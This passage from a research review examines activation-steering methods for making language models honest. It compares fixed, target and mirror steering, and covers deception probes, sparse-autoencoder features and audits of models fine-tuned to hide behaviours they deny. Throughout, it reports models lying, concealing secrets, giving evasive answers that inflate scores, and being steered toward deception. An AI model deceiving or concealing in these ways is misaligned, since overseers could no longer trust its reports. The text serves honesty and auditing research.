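Suppose honest replies average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, dishonest replies average −2, and the boundary is at 0. The table shows three tokens, first at low strengths and then at the strengths the researchers chose for honesty on Llama.

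| Rule | Clearly dishonest token | Token just below the boundary | Honest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −3 | −0.2 | 2 |
| Fixed, α = 1 | 1 | 3.8 | 6 |
| Target, α = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mirror, α = 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Fixed, α = 4 | 13 | 15.8 | 18 |
| Target, α = 36 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Mirror, α = 4 | 21 | 1.4 | 2 |

At α = 1, mirror steering reflects a token to the same distance on the other side of the boundary. At α = 4, the token lands seven times as far above the boundary as it started below it. Target steering at α = 36 sets the target 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest reply. That is less extreme for a single token than for a whole reply, because s measures the spread of averages over whole replies and single tokens vary more. Both rules still make large changes to the tokens they steer at these settings, so any saving comes from the tokens they leave unchanged.

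The two selective rules differ most for the middle token. Target steering moves it by 20.2 units, almost as far as the clearly dishonest token, while mirror steering moves it by only 1.6. If many harmless tokens lie just below the boundary, target steering will disrupt them badly.

Mirror steering is closely related to PPLM. Its correction is exactly one step of gradient descent, with step size α, on the squared shortfall max(0, m − ρ)². The correction shrinks to zero as a token approaches the boundary, whereas PPLM's sentiment updates kept their full length even when the text was already positive. PPLM limited how far the output moved in other ways, such as a KL penalty and blending with the base model's probabilities. The threshold determines whether a token is corrected, but it doesn't cap the size of the correction or check whether the resulting text is still probable under the base model.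 It also adds almost no computation. On Llama, all three rules took about 61 milliseconds per token, the same as no steering.

### Honesty gained and ability lost

The researchers tested the rules on 112 new scenarios in which the system prompt told the model to deflect. They used GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to score the replies for honesty and coherence from 0 to 100. They tried every layer and several strengths for each rule, then chose the setting with the highest honesty score among those that kept at least 90 per cent of the coherence of an honest, unsteered reply. Layer 26 of 80 was best for all three rules.

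| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | Honesty, steering only the reply | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to deflect, unsteered | 24 | – | 94 | – |
| Fixed steering | 75 | 38 | 89 | about 69% |
| Target steering | 77 | 42 | 87 | 65.8% |
| Mirror steering | 62 | 42 | 89 | 78.9% |
| Told to be honest, unsteered | 93 | – | 95 | – |

(Without steering, Llama scores 82.2 per cent on MMLU.)

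Steering closed between 55 and 77 per cent of the gap between the dishonest and the honest prompt. The researchers seem to have used the same scenarios to choose the settings and to report results, which would inflate the scores a little. But the strengths they chose for target and mirror steering were the highest they tried, so mirror steering might have reached more than 62 at a higher strength.

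Between half and three quarters of the improvement disappeared when the researchers steered only the tokens that the model generated, and not the prompt. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer. This fits Luikham's finding that vectors from the last prompt token steer best, but it also raises Glover's question again of whether such vectors suppress deception or only an instruction to deceive.

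Two of the three rules greatly reduced the model's ability. Fixed steering lowered its MMLU score by about 13 points and target steering by 16, compared with three for mirror steering. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the steered model's answers to everyday requests with those of the unsteered model, so a win rate of 50 per cent would mean no loss. Mirror steering won about 42 per cent of the comparisons, and fixed and target steering only about 9 per cent each.

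On Llama, target steering did so badly because tokens from everyday requests and exam questions have projections near or below the honesty boundary. The rule treats these tokens as dishonest and moves them all the way to the target. Mirror steering barely moves them, as the middle column of the worked example shows. Adding neutral text to the data that sets the boundary might fix target steering, but Herbster and colleagues did not test this.

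On Qwen, target steering lowered MMLU scores by at most 0.6 points, which supports the explanation that Llama's boundary happens to be badly placed. But the threshold was also less useful on Qwen. Fixed steering raised honesty from 31 to 80, while target steering raised it to 66 and mirror steering to 54. Coherence was 92 or 93 with all three methods, so a developer who cared only about these scores would choose fixed steering.

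The strongest evidence for the threshold comes from toxicity, a trait that wasn't used to develop the method. A malicious prompt had lowered Llama's non-toxicity score to 19.6. Fixed steering raised it to 85.0, but at a strength where the model won only 6 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons. Target and mirror steering raised it to 83.1 and 79.0, and kept win rates between 44 and 53 per cent at every strength. Most ordinary text is probably well on the non-toxic side of the threshold, but an answer to an exam question is harder to classify as admitting or hiding a failure.

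Fixed steering also made the model repeat itself in longer conversations. A simulated user held 20 five-turn conversations with the model, some based on real scandals such as Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and pressed it on a different concealed fact in each turn. All three rules kept the model honest and coherent throughout, but it reused the most sentences and four-word phrases from earlier turns under fixed steering. Under mirror steering it reused about as many as an honest, unsteered model, and target steering fell in between.

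### MASK and the problem of evasive answers

The researchers tried the same honesty vector on four tests it was not built for. One was MASK, which counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's own belief. Its roughly 1,500 examples include requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or repeat an earlier false claim. Herbster and colleagues describe these requests as instructed dishonesty, but Ren and colleagues filtered out prompts that explicitly order a lie, so MASK is a better test of transfer than that description implies.

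Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6 per cent to 81.2 with target steering, 77.1 with fixed steering and 75.5 with mirror steering. Qwen's score rose from 63.2 per cent to between 76.0 and 78.8.

These percentages are easy to misread because MASK's standard score is the share of answers that are not lies. It therefore includes evasive answers, refusals, and cases in which the model has no clear belief to contradict because it answers neutral questions inconsistently. When Ren and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B, 24.7 per cent of answers were honest, 44.9 per cent were lies, and the remaining 30.4 per cent were evasions or cases without a clear belief, which gives a score of 55.1. Herbster and colleagues describe their score as the fraction of honest answers, but they almost certainly used the same scoring, because their baseline of 53.6 is close to 55.1.

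Steering reduced lies from 46.4 to 18.8 per cent. Herbster and colleagues report only the combined score, so it is unclear how many of the lies that disappeared were replaced by honest answers. Plainly honest answers doubled to about 51 per cent if the share of evasions and unclear beliefs stayed at about 30 per cent, but remained at about 25 per cent if every lie that disappeared became an evasion.

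A loss of ability can also raise this score. In Ren and colleagues' results, a Llama model with one billion parameters scores 86.9, higher than any of the steered models. It lies in only 13.1 per cent of cases, but it is plainly honest in only 13.9 per cent, because it rarely has a consistent belief or gives a clear answer. If Herbster and colleagues also steered the model while asking the neutral questions, some of target steering's 81.2 per cent could come from the damage that lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. This is less of a concern for mirror steering's 75.5 per cent.

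In the researchers' own 112 scenarios, evasion earned less credit. The judge's instructions assign 0 to 14 points to confident deception, 45 to 59 to non-committal avoidance, and 60 or more to at least partial disclosure. A model that stopped denying its failure but dodged the question could gain 40 points without revealing anything, but it could not score above 59. Target steering averaged 77, so at least 44 per cent of its replies must have disclosed something. That minimum assumes that every disclosure scored 100 and every other reply scored 59. Mirror steering averaged 62, which guarantees only 7 per cent by the same calculation. The true shares are probably higher, but the averages alone cannot establish this.

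### Among Us, AuditBench and emergent misalignment

*Among Us* is a party game in which most players are crewmates and a few are secret impostors, who must lie during group discussions to avoid being found out. In Herbster and colleagues' version, language models play all the roles. Nobody scripts the lies, which arise because they help the impostors win. The researchers steered only the two impostors toward honesty. On Llama, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49 to 95 per cent with target steering and to 80 per cent with mirror steering. It also rose on Qwen.

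Counting wins avoids having to score evasive answers, but an impostor can lose by playing badly as well as by being honest. Herbster and colleagues argue that the result reflects honesty because their selective rules cause no measurable loss of ability, but their MMLU and AlpacaEval results show a loss for target steering on Llama. Mirror steering's 80 per cent is therefore more informative, though smaller. The researchers could have tested whether bad play explains the result by steering the impostors with a random vector of equal size, but they report no such control.

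AuditBench approaches honesty from the side of someone investigating a model. Its developers fine-tuned models to have a hidden behaviour that they deny when asked. An investigator, itself an AI agent, then tries to identify the behaviour with a set of tools, one of which lets it question the model under steering. Herbster and colleagues replaced the benchmark's honesty-steering tool with their own and tested it on two groups of models that had been through adversarial training:

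| Investigator's tool | Share of hidden behaviours found |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.42–0.44 |
| Original honesty steering | 0.35–0.39 |
| Target or mirror steering | 0.83–0.91 |

Evasions cannot inflate this result, because the investigator has to name the behaviour. General damage to the model is also an unlikely explanation, since a confused model would not reliably reveal the right secret. AuditBench is therefore the most convincing of the four tests. It is less certain that the models were lying before they were steered, because they may not represent their denials as false, a doubt Cooney and colleagues also raised about models trained to deceive. This matters little to an auditor, as long as steering reveals the behaviour.

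The fourth test concerned emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, and its MASK score fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Target steering raised it to 79.4 and mirror steering to 74.6, both well above the original model's score. Steering had raised the original model to nearly the same scores, so the vector seems to bring both models to a similar level of honesty rather than undo what the fine-tuning did.

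Other results from the same test support this reading and suggest that a model can lie less while still giving harmful advice. Fine-tuning had raised the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and steering lowered it only to 24.2 per cent (target) and 20.8 per cent (mirror).

In both AuditBench and the misalignment test, the researchers computed the vector on the original Llama and applied it to versions that they or others later fine-tuned. An auditor could therefore compute a vector on a trusted model and reuse it on a suspect model fine-tuned from it. Herbster and colleagues infer that fine-tuning does not rotate the honesty direction. The experiments show only that the original direction still works, and do not measure the angle between it and a direction computed on the fine-tuned model.

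### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Several evaluations have found that simpler methods beat steering. Herbster and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which plain prompts outperformed methods that edit hidden states. They also cite a comparison of honesty techniques by Rowan Wang and other Anthropic researchers, who reported that steering had only a weak effect and fine-tuning a stronger one. The comparison used five settings where models state things they believe to be false. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised honesty in these settings from 27 to 65 per cent.

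Herbster and colleagues reply that the earlier vectors came from less suitable training data and that their own success depended on searching every layer. They point out that their steering removed 60 per cent of the dishonesty on MASK, whereas Anthropic's removed 15 per cent. Even fixed steering, the method that earlier studies used, reached 77.1 per cent on MASK with the new vector, which supports their reply. The threshold therefore can't be the reason for the improvement, which leaves the data and the layer as likely causes.

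The comparison of 60 with 15 per cent is weaker evidence because the two studies used different models and tests. On the same scale, Anthropic's fine-tuning removed about 52 per cent of the dishonesty (38 of 73 points), not far from what Herbster and colleagues achieved with steering.

MASK itself allows a somewhat closer comparison. Ren and colleagues tried two ways of making Llama 2 more honest. One added a line to the system prompt asking for honest and truthful answers. The other, LoRRA, trains small adapters to shift the model's hidden states toward those it has under an honest prompt. The table gives the share of lies each method removed, assuming the reported gains are percentage points.

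| Model | Method | Lies before | Share of lies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Honesty prompt | 21.5% | 57% |
| Llama-2-7B | LoRRA | 21.5% | 31% |
| Llama-2-13B | Honesty prompt | 24.7% | 36% |
| Llama-2-13B | LoRRA | 24.7% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Fixed steering | 46.4% | 51% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Target steering | 46.4% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mirror steering | 46.4% | 47% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed steering | 36.8% | 42% |
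| Qwen3.6-27B | Target steering | 36.8% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Mirror steering | 36.8% | 35% |

One sentence in the prompt thus did about as well on the smallest model as target steering did on the largest. The table cannot rank the methods, because the models are years apart and evasions may account for part of every figure, but it does show why the comparison should include a prompt. Herbster and colleagues tested an honest instruction, which scored 93 in their scenarios, but only in place of the malicious one. They do not report what happens when a developer adds a request for honesty while the malicious instruction remains, which is the situation their steering is meant for.

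Prompting for honesty can also fail, because an attacker who controls the system prompt can delete the request and a fine-tuned model may ignore it. Steering acts on the model's hidden states regardless of the prompt, but it requires access to the model's internals.

The most realistic test of the competing methods uses models that learned to mislead during ordinary commercial training. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they have learned the facts. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about such subjects and checked the answers against more than 1,500 verified facts.

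Three methods worked most reliably, and steering was not among them:

- Dropping the chat format. The model continues a document in which a censored assistant dodges the question and an "Unbiased AI" then answers it.
- Filling the context with examples. The model first sees 16 of its own truthful answers to unrelated questions.
- Fine-tuning on general honesty data. Over ten attempts at each question, this raised the share of facts that the smaller model revealed from 26 to 73 per cent.

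The first two methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method eliminated false answers. Not all of the gain came from greater honesty. Examples of ordinary chat unrelated to truthfulness also made the answers noticeably more honest, so a long context may simply weaken the model's trained censorship.

Herbster and colleagues' objection about layers applies here in part. Casademunt and colleagues tuned their steering at only two depths, half and three quarters of the way through the network. Herbster and colleagues found that the best layer for Llama was a third of the way through, which is neither of those depths. But the best layer for their Qwen model was exactly halfway, so a poor choice of layer is not an obvious explanation for the weaker result, although the two studies used different Qwen models.

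The objection about data is harder to dismiss. Casademunt and colleagues made one of their two vectors from a single pair of replies, and the other from pairs in which the model makes the same statement after being told to be accurate or inaccurate. Neither dataset resembles the 50 scenarios in which a model admits or conceals its own failure. Trying the vector from those scenarios on the censored models would be a fair test of the objection, particularly because answers from those models score well only if they state the facts.

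## Directions and features that detect deception but fail to control it

Steering with a classifier assumes that whatever detects an attribute can also produce it. Herbster and colleagues could not test this assumption because their probe's weights pointed in almost the same direction as the difference of means. When the two directions differ, the one that detects the attribute better often steers the model less well. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes an extreme case, where a linear probe can detect information in a model's hidden states that has no effect on the output.

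### Probe weights and the difference of means

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) traces the problem back to inference-time intervention, a method for making answers more truthful that Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2023. Li's team trained a logistic-regression probe on every attention head and intervened on the heads whose probes were most accurate. When they compared several directions to add to those heads' outputs, the difference of means worked clearly better than the probes' own weights, so the probes were less useful for choosing a direction than for choosing which heads to steer.

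Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, compared three kinds of probe on truthfulness, humour, creativity, quality and appropriateness. They used four models with about seven billion parameters each, and scored steering by the change in behaviour relative to the rise in perplexity. More accurate probes clearly steered better only for truthfulness. Even for truthfulness, logistic regression beat the difference of means on two models and lost to it on the other two.

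Appropriateness meant refusing toxic requests and complying with harmless ones. Logistic regression detected appropriateness with about 90 per cent accuracy in the chat version of Llama 2. But steering along the appropriateness directions made models comply more, or refuse more, whether or not the request was toxic. Principal component analysis detected appropriateness poorly, yet it produced the direction with the largest effect on compliance.

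A direction that detects deception perfectly can still be a flawed steering vector. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, where the first is a lie signal plus noise from something irrelevant, such as the topic, and the second is the same noise alone. Lies and honest replies differ by 1 on average in the first number and not at all in the second, so the difference of means is (1, 0). If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, this direction ranks a lie above an honest reply only 64 per cent of the time. Subtracting the second number from the first removes the noise, so the direction (1, −1) detects lies perfectly. But steering toward deception along this direction also lowers the second number, which lying does not change on average.

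Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, study the whole range between these two directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance of the hidden states within each group, and I is the identity matrix. In the toy example, w_λ is proportional to (4 + λ, −4). Its direction approaches that of (1, −1) as λ shrinks to zero and that of (1, 0) as λ grows.

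One study tested directions from 13 values of λ, along with the plain difference of means, on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. It compared all the directions at the same KL divergence on unrelated Wikipedia sentences, so that none would steer better simply by disturbing the model more. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached 0.60 to 0.89. However, the directions that steered best were much closer to the difference of means than the best probes were.

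For truthfulness, steering with the best probe shifted the models' preference for true over false answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as steering with the difference of means. For sentiment, the two methods did about equally well. A classifier's weights may therefore work for the attributes on which researchers developed controlled generation, such as sentiment, but fail for truthfulness. However, Sadeghi and Becker measured truthfulness on TruthfulQA, so their result concerns common misconceptions rather than lies.

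### Invented countries and the direction for refusal

Failures can go beyond a weak effect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model made up an answer about 70 per cent of the time, yet from layer 5 onwards a linear probe separated invented subjects from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000.

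They built two directions for detection and one for control:

- The data-driven detector is the difference of means between questions about invented and real things, at the last prompt token.
- The hand-picked detector comes from the model's final step, which stores a vector for every token in the vocabulary. It is the average vector of cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", minus that of confident ones, such as "Paris".
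- The refusal direction, meant for control, uses the same recipe with words such as "No" and "cannot" against words such as "Yes".

The hand-picked detector has a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction, an angle of about 83 degrees. The data-driven detector's cosine is −0.06, close to chance. When Galeone and colleagues added the data-driven detector to the hidden states, Gemma refused less and fabricated more. Adding the hand-picked detector cut fabrication from about 70 to 40 per cent and caused no refusals on 50 real questions. The failure in the paper's title therefore applies fully only to the data-driven detector, not to the one with the well-known 83-degree angle.

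The angle may also reflect the choice of words. "I" is on the favoured list for both hand-picked directions and "The" is on the disfavoured list for both, while "It" is favoured for one and disfavoured for the other. If the vectors for different words were all perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Galeone and colleagues found cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, and nearly the same value in Gemma before and after instruction tuning. They interpret this similarity as a regularity that models acquire in pretraining, but using the same word lists throughout could produce much of it.

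To bridge the gap, they rotated the hand-picked detector towards refusal:

d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_refuse⊥

The last term is the part of the refusal direction that is perpendicular to the detecting direction. At 15 degrees, the result combines 97 per cent of the detecting direction with 26 per cent of the perpendicular one. On a harder set of questions, refusals rose from 40 to 73 per cent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 per cent for plausible ones, such as the Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions.

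This test compared rotation only with no steering, so it is unclear how much the rotation contributed. In a preliminary test on 20 invented subjects, the model refused 85 per cent of the time with the unrotated detector and 90 per cent with the rotated one, a difference of one question. On a similar mix of invented subjects, the unrotated detector had cut fabrication by about 30 points, not far below the average gain of 40 points after rotation.

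Galeone and colleagues warn against using the angle between the detection and control directions to predict whether a behaviour is steerable. Their counterexample is the habit of wrapping data in code-formatting marks. One hand-picked direction both detected and eliminated this habit, yet a data-driven detector for it was nearly perpendicular to that direction. A small Llama model also had a cosine of 0.20 between its detection and refusal directions, and it refused every question about invented things without any steering. In Gemma, formatting and refusal differed in how well the direction that controlled each behaviour could also detect it. The formatting direction had an AUROC near 1, while the refusal direction reached only about 0.7.

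Sadeghi and Becker's second experiment suggests why the difference of means backfired here when it steered best elsewhere. They built a direction for "unknown" by contrasting obscure factual questions the models could not answer correctly, most of which they declined to answer, with ones they could. Adding this direction made the models decline 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where they had given wrong and inconsistent answers, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had repeated the same wrong answer. Galeone and colleagues instead contrasted two kinds of question, regardless of how Gemma had answered them, so their vector described the input and nothing in its construction tied it to refusing.

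Even the successful vector added almost no knowledge. Sadeghi and Becker tested it on questions that the model had answered wrongly but got right in at least one of five further attempts. Steering with the vector corrected 3 to 11 per cent of these wrong answers, compared with 6 to 9 per cent for random directions.

### Three tests on deception

Bajwa and Poesio compared detection and steering for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama 3.1 8B. For deception, they cut the last five words from true statements and presented the rest as the words of an assistant that the prompt described as either honest or deceptive. They built the directions from the hidden states over these fragments, so the honest and deceptive groups had identical wording.

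The table shows which direction performed best on kinds of data the researchers had not used for training. To measure steering, they had the model read a transcript of an honest assistant while they steered the transcript's hidden states, then asked it to answer yes or no to whether the assistant had been deceptive.

| Behaviour | Best detector | AUROC | Best steering direction |
|---|---|---|---|
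| Deception | Logistic regression | 0.722 | Difference of means |
| High stakes | Logistic regression | 0.774 | Difference of means |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means at the last token | 0.879 | Logistic regression with learned token weights |

The reversal for sycophancy probably has more to do with the data than with sycophancy itself. The replies followed a template and differed mainly in the last word, which either repeated the user's claim or corrected it. Averaging over all tokens diluted this difference, while the probe with learned weights could concentrate on that word. The difference of means from the last token was the best detector and might also have been the best steering vector, but Bajwa and Poesio never steered with it.

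The yes-or-no question also measures what the model says about someone else's honesty, which may not match its own behaviour. When Llama wrote replies itself and a judge model rated their deceptiveness from 1 to 10, steering changed the average by at most 1.4 points on one set of scenarios and 1.3 on the other. At the largest coefficients on the second set, coherence fell to about 3 and 4 out of 10. The difference of means changed Llama's verdicts on transcripts more than logistic regression did, but neither direction gave much control over how deceptive its own replies were. For sycophancy, the difference of means at a coefficient of 1 raised the judge's rating on maths questions from about 1 to 9.4, but the yes-or-no measure moved the opposite way and coherence dropped to 4.2.

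*Rift* reports a more complete failure on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. When any answer without the correct word counted as a lie, adding a difference-of-means vector for lying seemed to work on all eight facts, but the answers were incoherent. Requiring a specific, plausible false answer reduced the score to zero out of eight at every layer and strength. Moderate steering only made the model say it was unsure. Subtracting the vector while the model was lying did not restore the true answer in any of eight cases.

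The paper contrasts this failure with an AUROC of 0.93 for detection, but that figure belongs to a different classifier. To compare model families, its author, Petr Nyoma, described each hidden state by its similarity to 48 neutral prompts, trained a probe on one family's descriptions and tested it on another's. The steering vector that failed was a difference of means within one model. Most of the lies came from prompts that announced a fiction game, which could be why the steered model sounded as if it were writing fiction. With only eight attempts, zero successes is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 37 per cent. In another of the paper's experiments, steering a small GPT-2 that had learned to lie in response to a trigger raised its correct answers from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20.

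In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and included random directions. They computed other directions by having the model play deceptive and honest roles, averaging the hidden states for each group, and subtracting one average from the other. The "published" direction used earlier researchers' set of roles, and the "extended" one added characters who deny what they know or honestly admit ignorance. For comparison, they trained a logistic-regression probe on statements that models had produced under instructions to be honest or dishonest.

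The steering test used 27 scenarios in which the model had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. An AI grader that was not told which condition each answer came from scored the answers 1 for disclosing the fact, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none.

| Direction | Average detection AUROC on five sets of lies | Disclosure when steered towards deception | Disclosure when steered towards honesty |
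|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Extended role directions | 0.899 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Published role directions | 0.798 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Logistic-regression probe | 0.778 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Two random directions | – | 0.48 and 0.52 | 0.43 and 0.46 |

The published direction and the probe detected lies about equally well, but only the published direction clearly reduced disclosure. This agrees with the earlier evidence favouring differences of means. The evidence for steering towards honesty is much weaker, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase starts at zero even for the extended direction. Answers steered towards deception also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so Al Zami and colleagues think the effect may work through speaking style. The test used only one answer per scenario and two random directions, so it can detect only large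 effects.

Another direction in the study comes from contrasting questions Llama can answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial of knowledge. Subtracting this direction raised the share of questions where Llama denied knowing the answer from 5 to 70 per cent, although the model still gave the right answers in a separate check. Random directions of the same size raised the share by at most 10 points. Adding the direction had no usable effect, though it might have been expected to reduce denials. The study identified denials by pattern matching, and the run was small, but this is another case in which inducing falsehoods was easier than removing them.

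### Switching individual features on and off

A direction for deception might fail because it mixes several things together, so researchers have looked for smaller units using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express a hidden state as a sum of many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model usually labels each feature based on the text that activates it.

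In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from lying by changing such features. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing faction and the others demand to know which side that player is on. The prompt told models to play ruthlessly to win, and all 38 models lied at least once. In one version, Llama 3.3 70B claimed "I am a Snail" while leading the Slugs.

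The researchers tested more than 100 features with labels related to deception, including one for "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Llama continued to lie even when they turned these features down as far as the software allowed. Turning down a banana feature in the same software could stop Llama from mentioning bananas, so the controls evidently worked for topics. Changing features related to the player's identity often produced repetitive loops.

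The labels may explain the failure, since a feature that activates on text about betrayal need not be active when a model betrays someone. When DeLeeuw and colleagues examined lies by a Gemma 2 model, the features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive, while one for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. Turning down a feature that is already inactive should make no difference. Herbster and colleagues reduced lying in the same Llama model with a direction built from examples of its behaviour, so the Llama results do not show that the model cannot be steered.

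Choosing a feature because it is a good detector does not ensure that it can control the model's behaviour either. Galeone and colleagues found a feature that activated on 88 per cent of invented subjects and on no real ones, but amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not increase refusals.

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) instead chose features by their effect on the model's answer. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but approximates what an MLP computes, which lets researchers trace how features in one layer influence those in the next. The team gave Alibaba's four-billion-parameter Qwen3 a secret word that "needs to stay hidden" and asked for the word. Starting from words such as "hidden", they followed the connections to the output and kept the 112 features that, when changed, flipped the answer between concealing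 and revealing the secret.

They then steered the ten most common features together. Turning them down made the model reveal the word in every case where it had concealed it, while turning them up made it conceal the word in 21 per cent of the cases where it had revealed it. Steering only the two most connected features, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information" in the transcoder, had similar effects. Turning down these two stopped concealment in all cases, compared with an average of 45.8 per cent for other pairs from the top ten.

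This shows control over the answer, but it is weak evidence about deception. Keeping a password secret because the user's instructions require it does not necessarily mislead anyone, yet Lim and colleagues counted any answer without the word as deceptive. The control features came from the same list of 112 features, all of which had already flipped an answer, so the comparison shows that some of these features are stronger than others, but not what changing arbitrary features by the same amount would do.

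One result suggests such a control is needed. Turning the ten features up should have strengthened concealment, but it made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had been hidden. The procedure adds or subtracts five times a feature's activation, so an active feature ends up at six times or minus four times its normal value. Either change may be large enough to disrupt the model's ability to follow the instruction. The method also leaves inactive features at zero, which may be one reason it was worse at inducing concealment than at stopping it.

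### Possible reasons for the gap

Model size explains only some of the failures. Rift's steering failed on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and Galeone and colleagues' failed on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, while the best honesty results in the previous two sections come from 70-billion-parameter models. But the labelled features and Al Zami and colleagues' logistic-regression probe had little effect on models with 70 billion parameters, and Huan and colleagues made an eight-billion-parameter Llama more honest. Steering also became harder when Galeone and colleagues moved to the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. A larger model may be necessary for some kinds of control, but some good detectors are still poor steering vectors in larger models.

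How well a vector steers also depends on which tokens it is built from. In Luikham's experiments, the best steering vectors came from the last prompt token, where probes could barely detect deception. This could help explain Bajwa and Poesio's weak results, since they built their vectors from reply tokens. It does not explain why Galeone and colleagues' data-driven vector backfired, because that vector also came from the last prompt token.

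The best layer for detection can also differ from the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), a study of multimodal models, concludes that probes work best where a representation is fully separable, while steering works best earlier, before the model has committed to a particular token. Bajwa and Poesio found the same order for sycophancy, which they detected best at layer 19 and steered best at layers 6 to 10. For deception, however, the best detection layer was within the range they steered, so a layer mismatch cannot explain the weak control.

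More direct evidence suggests that detectors often respond to wording. Al Zami and colleagues built one direction using only the added roles, which deny or admit knowledge. At a strict threshold, it flagged 88 per cent of the lies in which Llama denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, but also 95 per cent of the honest denials. It flagged none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. When they compared only lies and honest replies that consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," the AUROCs of their three main role directions fell to between 0.71 and 0.72, while random directions scored up to 0.73.

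*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) found an even larger drop. For each of five base models, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes distinguished the hidden states of the two copies with AUROCs of at least 0.9997, but when Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUROCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Probes could also distinguish two copies fine-tuned on data unrelated to honesty, so a near-perfect score can partly reflect which copy produced the hidden states. Steering was inconclusive about control because coefficients large enough to change the results often made the text repetitive.

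If a vector encodes a phrase, a fictional setting or the identity of a fine-tuned copy, there is little reason to expect adding it to make a model lie or tell the truth. Wording is a good explanation for Rift's fictional answers and for the poor transfer of many probes, but it fits Galeone and colleagues' detector less well. A single attention head in Gemma also separated obscure real subjects from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, which suggests that the model represents how familiar a subject is and not only how its name looks.

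Finally, deception may not correspond to a single direction. Galeone and colleagues' two detectors were both nearly perfect, although the angle between them was about 83 degrees. When many directions can detect an attribute, a researcher who finds one still knows little about which of them, if any, the model uses to produce its answer. The toy example shows that this can happen even with a simple attribute, because a probe can improve its score by cancelling noise.

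Control is still possible when there are many directions. Luikham's two nearly perpendicular vectors from the last prompt token reduced spontaneous omission by similar amounts. In Zolfaghari's fine-tuned models, the hidden states at the most separable layers were close to one-dimensional in Llama and Qwen but spread over at least 60 effective dimensions in Gemma. If the number of dimensions limits steering, single vectors should work better on Llama and Qwen than on Gemma. Nobody seems to have tested this on all three with the same prompts, the same construction of the vectors and equally strong random controls.

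## How steering damages text, and how the damage is measured

A vector that controls an attribute is of little use if the text becomes incoherent before the attribute has changed enough. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured this damage for ordinary difference-of-means vectors. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at one layer towards 50 behaviours, ranging from writing in capital letters to deceiving the user or impersonating Marie Curie. For comparison, they prompted Llama and a GPT-4 model to produce the same behaviours. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100.

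Steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence, while prompted ones averaged about 88. Steered replies scored 44.0 for relevance to the user's question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Steering was only slightly better at producing misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, where the steered Llama scored 71.3 on the intended trait and the prompted Llama 69.4. For public figures, steering scored far lower than prompting, 51.4 against 89.1, which Bas and Novak attribute to the fact that steering can't supply knowledge about a person.

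The averages cover all trials, and Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20. If the coherence figure includes the largest of these, where coherence was close to zero, it understates the coherence possible at a well-chosen strength. Their two experiments also gave different results for which behaviours are easiest to steer. Overall, though, coherence and relevance fall steadily as the strength rises, while the trait score rises to a peak and then falls. Token reweighting has the same problem, which Zhong and colleagues call attribute collapse.

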